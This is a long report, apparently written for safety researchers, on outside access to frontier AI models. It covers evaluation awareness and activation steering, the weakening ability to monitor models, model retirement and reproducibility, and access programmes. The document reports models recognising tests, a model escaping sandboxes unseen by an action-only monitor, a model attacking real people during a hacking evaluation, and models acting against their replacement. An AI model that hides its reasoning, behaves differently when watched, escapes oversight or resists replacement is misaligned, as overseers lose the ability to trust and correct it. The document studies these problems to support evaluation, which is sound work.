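If an internal representation captures a model's suspicion that it is being tested, inhibiting that representation should make the model behave as it would in ordinary use. When Anthropic inhibited such representations in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased.

Apollo concludes that outside evaluators should get access to raw traces, activations, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and a way to steer the model if the lab's own testers have one. It expects isolated testing environments could protect the labs' secrets. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but most of its evidence comes from experiments that the labs ran or took part in.

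Findings from UK AISI in December 2026 make the concern more pressing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the institute's tests of models before release. In the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

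- In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.
- GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.
- In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to break out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

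When a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, an evaluator can't easily compare those runs with the rest. Only about 40 in 1,000 would be free of suspicion, and those might be unusual in other ways. The evaluator would have to create the comparison by editing traces or steering. The maths result is a reason to prefer steering activations, because a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of human work without writing out its reasoning can also think about being tested without writing that down.

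The sandbox figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). UK AISI also tested a version of the model with its safeguards off. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

### Whether white-box access is the remedy

One alternative is to build tests that models can't recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI lab as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. None of the models could reliably tell the simulation from real use. The method needs only ordinary access and avoids the risk that steering changes more than it should. But the study tested models from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and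 the method may not work as well on newer ones. In a later UK AISI evaluation, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 didn't spontaneously attempt sabotage, but the institute couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had affected them. Even the earlier study benefited from deeper access, since the team could read full reasoning from Anthropic's models but not from GPT-5.

Evaluators can also get useful evidence from a model that suspects a test, as long as it misbehaves. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an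 attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This makes failed tests easier to interpret, which answers half of Apollo's concern, but passed tests remain ambiguous.

Steering can have side effects. Honesty steering in AuditBench made models confess to things they hadn't done, and steering meant to stop a model suspecting a test might likewise make it more reckless or less competent. To check for this, an evaluator can steer by the same amount in a random direction. If misbehaviour rises as much as it did with the original steering, the increase has little to do with suspicion. The evaluator can also steer the model on tasks where suspicion shouldn't matter and see whether its performance falls.

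Labs have full access to their own models but don't always publish the answers to safety questions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos 5.2. A white-box analysis found that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit conversations, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. UK AISI's 96% doesn't conflict with the 43%, because it counts runs in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Outsiders with the same access could measure that effect themselves. Anthropic could also answer the question without granting access, by publishing rates of misconduct with and without steering.

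### What open-weight models can replace

Labs can reply that outsiders who want to study internals should use open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune such a model, read and change its activations, edit its reasoning and keep it indefinitely. Most of the studies in this section used open-weight models for these reasons.

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) shows what this freedom allows. The researchers gave 13 models a fictional user's personal details and tested whether the models revealed only what a task required. To switch reasoning off, they wrote a one-line trace saying that the thinking was finished. To make a model reason for longer, they replaced the end of its trace with words such as "Wait". When they raised the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the models' final answers leaked less, and the privacy score rose by about 10 percentage points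 on average. But the share of traces that contained private details also rose, by about 12 points.

The researchers also stopped the models after the reasoning, replaced each private detail in it with a placeholder, and then let the models answer. Privacy improved by about 3 points on average and usefulness fell by about 8. Green and colleagues say they chose open models partly because many closed APIs hide the raw trace, and partly to avoid undocumented processing of inputs and outputs. Their results therefore don't show whether the hidden traces of Claude or GPT models contain as much private information, although far more people use those models as assistants.

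Hardware is the main practical obstacle. One part of an agent benchmark took Green and colleagues up to 18 hours on two high-end processors, and they found that the full benchmark required too much computing for their main analysis. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service funded by the US National Science Foundation and led from Northeastern University, addresses this by running large open-weight models on shared computers, so researchers don't have to download them. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, and the service runs it and returns the results.

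The service makes large open-weight models affordable to study, but it doesn't host closed ones. A lab could run a similar service for its own models, like the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe. It would have to stop users from reconstructing the model from the values the service returned, which isn't a concern when the weights are already public.

How well open-weight models can stand in for closed ones depends partly on how far behind they are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately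 or not, so the private figure may be a better estimate of the gap on a new safety task.

Even a four-month lag can be longer than the time between releases. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. By the time an open-weight model reaches the level at which a dangerous trait first appeared in a closed model, the lab may have replaced that closed model.

### When a result carries over

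A smaller capability gap wouldn't make the models interchangeable, because they also differ in training data, safety training and sometimes architecture, and any of these can affect a trait. Emergent misalignment, for example, was clear in GPT-4o, but most of the 12 open-weight models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study didn't show it consistently. Someone who had tested only a few small open models might have concluded that insecure code was harmless training data. Yuan and colleagues' results on reasoning and honesty also overlapped little between models.

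A finding that a problem exists is more likely to carry over from one model to another than a finding about how often it occurs. When Järviniemi and colleagues put models from several companies in Mythos 5's position, they found similar failures, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. A researcher with only an open-weight model might have discovered this type of failure, but would have had no basis for estimating how often Mythos 5 would attack someone.

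Methods developed on open-weight models can carry over too. In *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to bring out its ordinary behaviour. Because they had planted the difference, they could check that steering brought out the right behaviour. That check isn't possible on a model whose true behaviour nobody knows, so it makes sense to develop such tools on open models first. The tools still need testing on each new target. In AuditBench, methods that worked on one group of models often failed on another, even though all the models came from the same Llama model.

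Outsiders can sometimes test whether a result from open models transfers to Fable 5.2. If fine-tuning experiments on open models suggest that a certain phrase triggers deception, anyone can send that phrase to Fable 5.2 and count the deceptive answers. If the experiments suggest instead that an internal feature causes the deception, the obvious test is to suppress that feature in Fable 5.2 and see whether the deception stops. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to the model's internals, can run that test.

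## Model retirement and unannounced changes

Outsiders can repeat a test only while the company still runs the model they tested with the same setup. The company may retire a snapshot, after which requests for it fail. It may point an existing model name at a newer version, so that requests still work but go to a different model. Or it may keep the model and change something around it, such as the system prompt, the classifiers or the default settings.

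| Event | Repeating a result | Comparing model generations | Checking a lab's past claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired snapshot | Impossible without special access | New tests can't include the old model | Outsiders have only the lab's report and any saved outputs |
| Name moved to a new version | A different result may only mean a different model | Two names in the comparison may lead to one model | The new model may pass where the old one would have failed |
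| Changed surroundings | The result may shift for no visible reason | A difference may come from the classifiers or prompts, not the models | The lab and the outsider may have tested different systems |

Planning ahead can't fully protect comparisons between model generations. Suppose someone invents a better test in 2027 of whether models recognise evaluations. To find out whether newer models do this more often, they would need to run the test on old models too, but by April of that year OpenAI will have shut down o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Saved answers from those models would be little help because they were responses to different tests.

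### How long a snapshot lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods over safety or compliance concerns. GPT-5 and o3, which shut down on 11 December 2026, got the full six months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting only three, and OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule.

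According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The page also lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. In late 2024, according to an older version of the page, Anthropic promised six months' notice for most models and a year of guaranteed availability.

The table counts lifetimes from the date in the snapshot's name, or from release for the Gemini models.

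| Model | Starting date | End of normal access | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (last snapshot) | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 26 months | 3 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
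| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | None listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |

*When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software developers cope with retirements, cites trackers that put a model's typical lifetime at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table, only Claude Opus 4.1 falls within the 6-to-12-month range, and the others last longer. The two Google models lasted a much shorter time.

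These lifetimes are short compared with the time research takes. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 publications and other records and found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. At that pace, a study of GPT-5 would come out in May 2026. Another team would have seven months to read it, get funding, and build and run the test before the model was retired, or three months if the study were of Opus 4.1.

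The 40 records weren't a random sample, and some fields are slower. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) puts the average gap in medicine at about six quarters (18 months) by mid-2026, which is longer than GPT-5's lifetime.

OpenAI may let some customers keep using a model after its shutdown date if they pay for dedicated capacity, which means computers reserved for them. Its retirement schedule lists no price and refers customers to the sales team. The offer could let a well-funded group replicate a study on a retired model, but a university group can't rely on it when planning a study.

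### When a different model answers

Google often handles retirement differently. In 2025, its cloud platform typically returned an error when a customer requested a retired model, according to Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*. Google similarly shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on its Gemini API in June 2026. But it now redirects requests for several later models to a successor.

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, lists two more redirects. Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. From 15 December, it will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced in October as its most capable model, to Gemini 4 Carbon.

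The redirect keeps a business's software working, but for researchers it is worse than an error. Suppose one team measures in November how often Gemini 2.5 Pro deceives, and a second team repeats the test in December. If the second team hasn't read the notice, it may report a failed replication without realizing that it tested a different model. Gemini 3.8 Flash no longer lets users set a temperature or prefill the answer, so a request that does either may fail and reveal the switch, but a request that does neither will get an ordinary answer.

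On 18 September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, so new teams lost access. Google said the models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice, but it deprecated 2.5 Pro about six weeks later.

Companies that resell access can also switch models themselves. In March 2026, after 11 days' notice, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A customer of Vercel, a web hosting company that also passes requests on to AI models, suspected a switch only because of unexpected results on a private benchmark, and asked about them in a forum thread, *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?* Vercel replied that it had rerouted requests to 3.1 Pro to avoid downtime.

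Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to one model in January 2026 and another in May. Researchers can avoid such names, but they can't tell from a specific name like "gemini-3.7-flash" that the model behind it might change too.

### Changes behind a fixed name

OpenAI tells customers that it won't change a pinned snapshot in ways that affect its outputs. Even if every company kept such a promise, the system around the model could still change. For example, Anthropic lowered its default top_p in May 2025, which removed some rare answers from models whose names and weights stayed the same. xAI's Grok model on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

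Researchers have studied this kind of drift since the early days of ChatGPT. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) recounts how Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months. Repeating a large set of questions every month is expensive, so later work has looked for cheaper ways to detect changes.

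Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap one. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers collect several replies at two different times and average each token's values. They then compute the average distance between the two sets:

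S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

Here ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) are the average log probabilities of token i at the two times, and n is the number of tokens. They shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate S each time to see whether the original value is larger than chance would produce. In tests on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

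Researchers monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them involving open-weight models. Fixed weights therefore don't guarantee a fixed service when another company runs the model. Their test can't show whether the provider changed the weights, the system prompt, the software or the hardware, and some of the changes may have had no effect on behaviour that matters for safety.

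The figures also don't show that closed models are more stable. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and Anthropic has never offered them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only text, not log probabilities. It searches for prompts whose answers change visibly after a tiny change to the model, then sends them again later. But its high sensitivity depends on a low temperature, which Anthropic's newer models don't support. *Behavioral Fingerprints* compares answers to a fixed set of ordinary prompts, which works on any model that accepts text.

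An alarm shows that something changed, but researchers have to repeat part of their test to learn whether the change matters for their study. If a model deceived 20% of the time in January and 25% in June, they would need about 1,100 answers from each month for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They also have to collect the January answers before they know they'll need them.

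### What reproducibility studies found

Many papers give too little detail to identify the exact model they tested. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. It found this problem in 73.6% of them, and none of the papers discussed it.

The team then measured how much the missing detail could matter. They told each model to protect a secret key, then attacked each one 1,000 times. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% of attacks, and the next leaked it in 16.1%. A paper that reported only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore mean a fairly robust model or one that leaked the key more than three times as often. The three GPT-4o snapshots all leaked it in about 1% of attacks or fewer, so the version doesn't always matter this much. In a test of hate speech detection, a 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 caught 82%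 of hateful posts, while an early 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo caught 41%.

Papers often omit the test date too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of language models, found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave one. Without a date, a reader can't tell whether a known change to the system came before or after the experiment.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to rerun published work, starting with 85 software engineering papers, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five would run. The team reproduced two of the five in part and none in full.

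Model retirement affected five of the 18 studies, while missing files and conflicting software versions affected six each. A determined team can sometimes rewrite missing code, but nobody outside OpenAI can restore a retired model.

One of the failures shows how hard it is to find the cause afterwards. The original paper reported that GPT-4 successfully translated Python programs into other languages 79.9% of the time, but Angermeir and colleagues got between 46% and 55%. The paper didn't specify which GPT-4 snapshot it used, so the gap could come from a different version, a change in the surrounding software or a mistake by either team.

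The largest count comes from medicine, where *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. For about 42% of these mentions, the company had already retired the model when the paper appeared or would retire it within two years. Where a retirement date existed, the median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. A third of the papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

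The 42% is already out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their dates in July 2026, OpenAI hadn't scheduled the end of GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which appear in 1,426 of the mentions. Both are now due to shut down in January 2027. The share would be about 58% if all those papers came out less than two years before the shutdown, but some came out earlier, so the true figure is lower. The team also used a GPT-4o snapshot to extract the model names, so outsiders will soon be unable to rerun that step of the study.

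These papers mostly use models as tools rather than test their safety, and a medical finding may still hold for a newer model. Because a safety finding is often about one particular model, losing access to that model is harder to work around.

A study of hosted models can become hard to repeat within weeks. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used a commercial hosting service to rank eight open models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt. When Sarkar checked the service about ten weeks later, it no longer offered four of the eight, and six other models mentioned in the study were also gone. Anyone with the hardware could still download open weights, but couldn't be sure of running exactly what the service had run.

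Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs and could use them to recalculate the scores and find errors in the analysis, but some questions required running the models again. An earlier version of the study had concluded that two companies' models were inaccessible for structural reasons. Sarkar later suspected that a 60-second time limit in the study's own software was the cause, but couldn't confirm this because the models had been retired, and withdrew the earlier conclusion. Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich had the same problem in 2024. After OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, others could inspect the data and code from their study but couldn't send its prompts to the model again.

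### Why preserved weights are not enough

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, acknowledges that retirement restricts research on past models. The company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their development and use before retiring them, and keeps the transcripts. It took these steps partly for safety, because in some tests Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement. OpenAI's retirement policy doesn't mention keeping weights.

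Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant API access liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for continued access partly because researchers found the model especially interesting, and it hasn't promised the same for other models.

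Weights are files of numbers on Anthropic's computers. Before an outsider can repeat an experiment with them, Anthropic has to load them onto suitable processors, let the outsider send requests, and recreate the conditions of the original test, including the conversation format, the default settings, and any classifiers or added instructions. The Claude app doesn't provide those conditions, because Anthropic adds its own system prompt there.

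A lab can keep an old model available through its API but remove controls that earlier experiments used. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects temperature, top_p and top_k on every model. A team that wants to repeat an Opus 3 experiment at a temperature of zero has to use an earlier version of the API, which is possible only while Anthropic supports one.

In a replication, small differences in hardware or software may change individual answers, but a model that deceived 20% of the time should still do so at about that rate. A missing classifier or a different system prompt, however, could change the rate. Labs would therefore need to preserve a record of the whole system alongside the weights.

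Preserving the weights still matters because deleting them would make replication impossible for everyone, including the lab. Anthropic could rerun a disputed test on a retired model and publish the answers. It also says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

### What it costs to keep old models running

Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing weights is cheap, but a model has to stay loaded on expensive processors to be available at any moment, even when few people use it. Those processors could otherwise serve a newer model with far more customers.

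Researchers rarely need an answer at once, however. The yearly cost of serving one old model is roughly

C = M + h × n × r

where M is the cost of maintaining its software, h is the number of hours it stays loaded, n is the number of processors it needs, and r is the hourly price of each. Suppose a model needs 32 processors at $3 an hour. Running it all year would cost about $841,000 plus maintenance. Running it for one week in every quarter would cost about $65,000 plus maintenance, or 8% as much for the processors.

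Researchers could submit their prompts in advance and collect the answers after the next session, much as they do with Anthropic's batch service for current models. A quarterly session would suit a large replication with a fixed set of prompts, but it would work poorly for exploratory research, where each question depends on the last answer. A small service with strict request limits would suit that work better, though the model would have to stay loaded for longer.

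The total would still grow with the number of models, as Anthropic says, but each one would add much less. Maintenance is harder to cut. Engineers have to keep old models working as processors and software change, and that work costs about the same whether a model runs for four weeks a year or all year.

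## Programmes that independent researchers can apply to

Academics and independent researchers can apply to the labs for support, but most of the programmes for safety research only pay for use of the public API, so a successful applicant still can't turn off Fable 5.2's reasoning or read GPT-6.2 Astra's traces. The programmes that relax safeguards are for security and biology.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Some subsidised API use, and some invited outsiders to test models before release, mostly for risks the company already considered a priority. The companies chose who got in, so they could favour research that suited them or posed less of a commercial threat. Researchers often couldn't access base models or study filters separately, although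 many APIs allowed fine-tuning. None of the six shared information on how people used their models.

### Research credits

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last a year and work with any of its public models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be currently affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research. Reviewers check that the proposal fits the programme's priorities and that the applicant is genuine. OpenAI also asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy first.

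If an OpenAI model cost as much as Fable 5.2, $1,000 would buy about 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That would be enough to detect a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, but not to measure its rate precisely.

The timetable is a problem for replication. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually wait four to six weeks after that for their credits. Someone who applied in October 2026 to repeat a finding on GPT-5 would get the credits after the model's shutdown on 11 December.

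OpenAI invites proposals on interpretability through its application portal, including on whether researchers can identify the concepts a model is using. The credits it offers don't include access to activations, so an applicant would have to infer those concepts from the model's text.

Anthropic has a similar scheme, the External Researcher Access Program, which provides free API credits for safety and alignment research. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* directs alignment researchers to the programme. In 2024, Anthropic asked applicants to email a research plan of two or three sentences with links to their most relevant work. In 2025, it said it couldn't give access to non-public or experimental models through the programme because of the volume of applications.

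Anthropic's AI for Science programme has been more generous than OpenAI's safety grants. Its help page lists up to $20,000 in credits over six months, with applications reviewed monthly, and Anthropic has since announced a significant expansion. The programme is mainly for people who use Claude to study other subjects, such as biology. It excludes fine-tuning and non-public models, which Anthropic reserves for a very limited number of partners that test models before release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* also supports the use of AI in research by faculty and postdoctoral researchers in fields such as mathematics and computer science.

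The Anthropic Fellows Program funds and mentors researchers for four months of safety research, but Anthropic says fellows mainly use open-weight models and public APIs. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, so a lot of safety research doesn't need special access, though fellows presumably choose projects that suit the access they have.

### Usage data and internal controls

Anthropic has occasionally given outsiders more than credits. In 2024, it took applications for a trial API that let people steer some of Claude's internal features. It warned that it couldn't admit everyone and might discontinue the service at any time. Users could steer only the features Anthropic offered, so they could test how suspecting an evaluation changes Claude's behaviour only if one of those features represented that suspicion. Even so, the trial showed that a lab can let outsiders alter a model's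 activations without giving them its weights.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, study about 250,000 Claude conversations. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers in the pilot wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered each question for every conversation. Software then grouped the answers into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories and the share of conversations in each. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work to Claude in more than half of the conversations.

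Because the researchers never saw the conversations, they couldn't check whether Claude had sorted them correctly. They tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. The changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, but those are the ones a safeguards researcher would most want to see.

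The publication terms were fairly strong. Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people misuse its models, confidential information and accuracy. The groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company, though the right to review accuracy leaves some room to dispute an unwelcome result. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. It hasn't decided how far to expand it, but interested researchers can fill out a form.

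Researchers can use usage data to measure how often a problem comes up in real conversations, but they need controls to change one factor and observe the effect. Open weights still offer the most complete set of controls. In its 2025 index of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, credited seven of eight companies with supporting external safety research by releasing model weights. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai released the weights of frontier models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba released those of lesser models. The institute credited the eighth company, Anthropic, with giving Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, employee-level access in 2024. None of these is a programme that an independent researcher could apply to.

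### Verified access for security and biology

Security specialists can get more than credits because they often need the answers that classifiers block. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved users get fewer such blocks on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
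| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme have to show government identification, describe their security work and accept the terms. By default, Anthropic keeps all participants' data so that it can look for misuse. It still bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

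On the API, an administrator turns on Defense Access for one workspace at a time. A researcher could therefore send the same security prompts to Opus 5.5 from a workspace with it and one without it, and see how the model responds to some prompts that the classifiers normally block. That would narrow the range of possible misbehaviour rates, though the remaining classifiers would still hide some of the model's behaviour. By default, Anthropic approves people to do security work on their own systems, so anyone who wants to study Claude itself should ask whether the approval covers that.

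OpenAI started with three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a request for a working exploit for a published vulnerability. Standard GPT-5.5 refused. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run the exploit against a live target.

The verified version of GPT-5.5 has less restrictive classifiers, so comparing it with the standard version shows roughly what the classifiers do. GPT-5.5-Cyber is less useful for this comparison because OpenAI trained it to be more permissive.

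In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Daybreak Blue provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds a model trained for security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that the security model completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's own test, compared with 1.5% for standard Sol. Researchers who test only the standard model could therefore badly understate the risk.

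Individuals can apply to Daybreak, but OpenAI doesn't promise them access to every security model or remove all refusals. When OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Cyber on 5 November, it at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

Biologists have similar but narrower options. OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service that answers in more detail on topics with both good and harmful uses. These institutions have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before giving them access. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program.

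### Whether alignment researchers can get the same

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives the security and life sciences programmes as examples of adjusted safeguards, but has no example for alignment. The Cyber Verification Program leaves all non-cyber safeguards in place, so a verified researcher can still trigger the classifiers for reasoning extraction and for work on building frontier language models. In mid-2026, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties* who was familiar with the security programmes couldn't recall any equivalent for the safeguards on AI research.

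Anthropic's security programme suggests that a similar programme for safety researchers would be feasible. It sets no default limit on the number of people with Defense Access, and it aims to decide on each application within two days. If security researchers can have fewer requests blocked by proving their identity and describing their work, a university team that wants to measure deception could go through a similar check.

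Alignment researchers are harder to vet than security teams. A security team can point to certifications, vulnerabilities it has reported or a contract to test a system, but alignment research has few credentials that a company can check as quickly. Anthropic's restrictions on AI development also partly protect it from competitors, and verifying a researcher's identity doesn't show that their results won't help a competitor. Neither problem applies to a researcher who wants to set the temperature on Opus 5.5 or turn off its reasoning.

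### Account bans and safe harbour

Safety researchers often try to make a model misbehave, and company rules may forbid this. Anthropic's policy prohibits jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) without prior authorisation. It also prohibits using Claude's outputs to train another model without permission. This could cover a study of whether a small model learns unwanted behaviour from Claude's answers. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow down their access or end it. Being blocked by a classifier doesn't by itself count as a violation.

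AI for Science grants don't exempt recipients from these rules, even for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws). Anthropic says it takes action when an organisation's rate of violating prompts reaches a certain threshold. This disadvantages researchers, since a university account that sends 900 harmful prompts out of 1,000 has a rate of 90%, while a business that sends the same 900 among a million ordinary prompts has a rate of 0.09%.

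A ban can also end a study partway through. A banned team may be unable to continue its saved conversations anywhere else, because Fable 5.2's reasoning is tied to the account that produced it. Opening another account to get around the ban would break the rules again.

OpenAI also holds its grant recipients to its usual policies and tells researchers who think it banned them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans. Those figures cover all users, including spammers and fraudsters, so they are weak evidence of how likely a researcher's appeal is to succeed.

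A 2024 proposal for a safe harbour would remove much of this risk. Companies would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows responsible disclosure rules. To keep attackers from abusing the protection, companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called companies' practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome" in a policy brief on the study behind the proposal. Researchers had to either wait for access programmes that didn't respond or risk losing their accounts.

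The terms of the OpenAI and Anthropic grants still fall short of that proposal. Programmes for reporting security flaws don't necessarily help either. A version of Anthropic's disclosure policy on HackerOne, a service for reporting such flaws, covers technical vulnerabilities in the company's systems but excludes red-teaming. Harrington and Vermeulen warned in 2024 that the safe harbours in such programmes might be too weak to stop legal fears from discouraging research.

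Labs reasonably worry that a blanket exemption would attract anyone willing to call themselves a researcher. That worry is a weaker reason to refuse protection to people whose identity and project a lab has already checked, as OpenAI does before it awards a grant.

### The argument for equal access

*Model access for third-parties* argues that safety groups outside the labs should get roughly the same models as the labs' own staff. It focuses mainly on using AI to speed up safety work. A lab might never release its best model, or might use it internally for months before releasing it. The post argues that these are bigger threats than safeguards, prices or a lack of fine-tuning.

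Let U(T) be how many times faster people work with the best model available at time T. If outsiders get each model after a delay of δ, insiders have an advantage of:

U(T) / U(T − δ)

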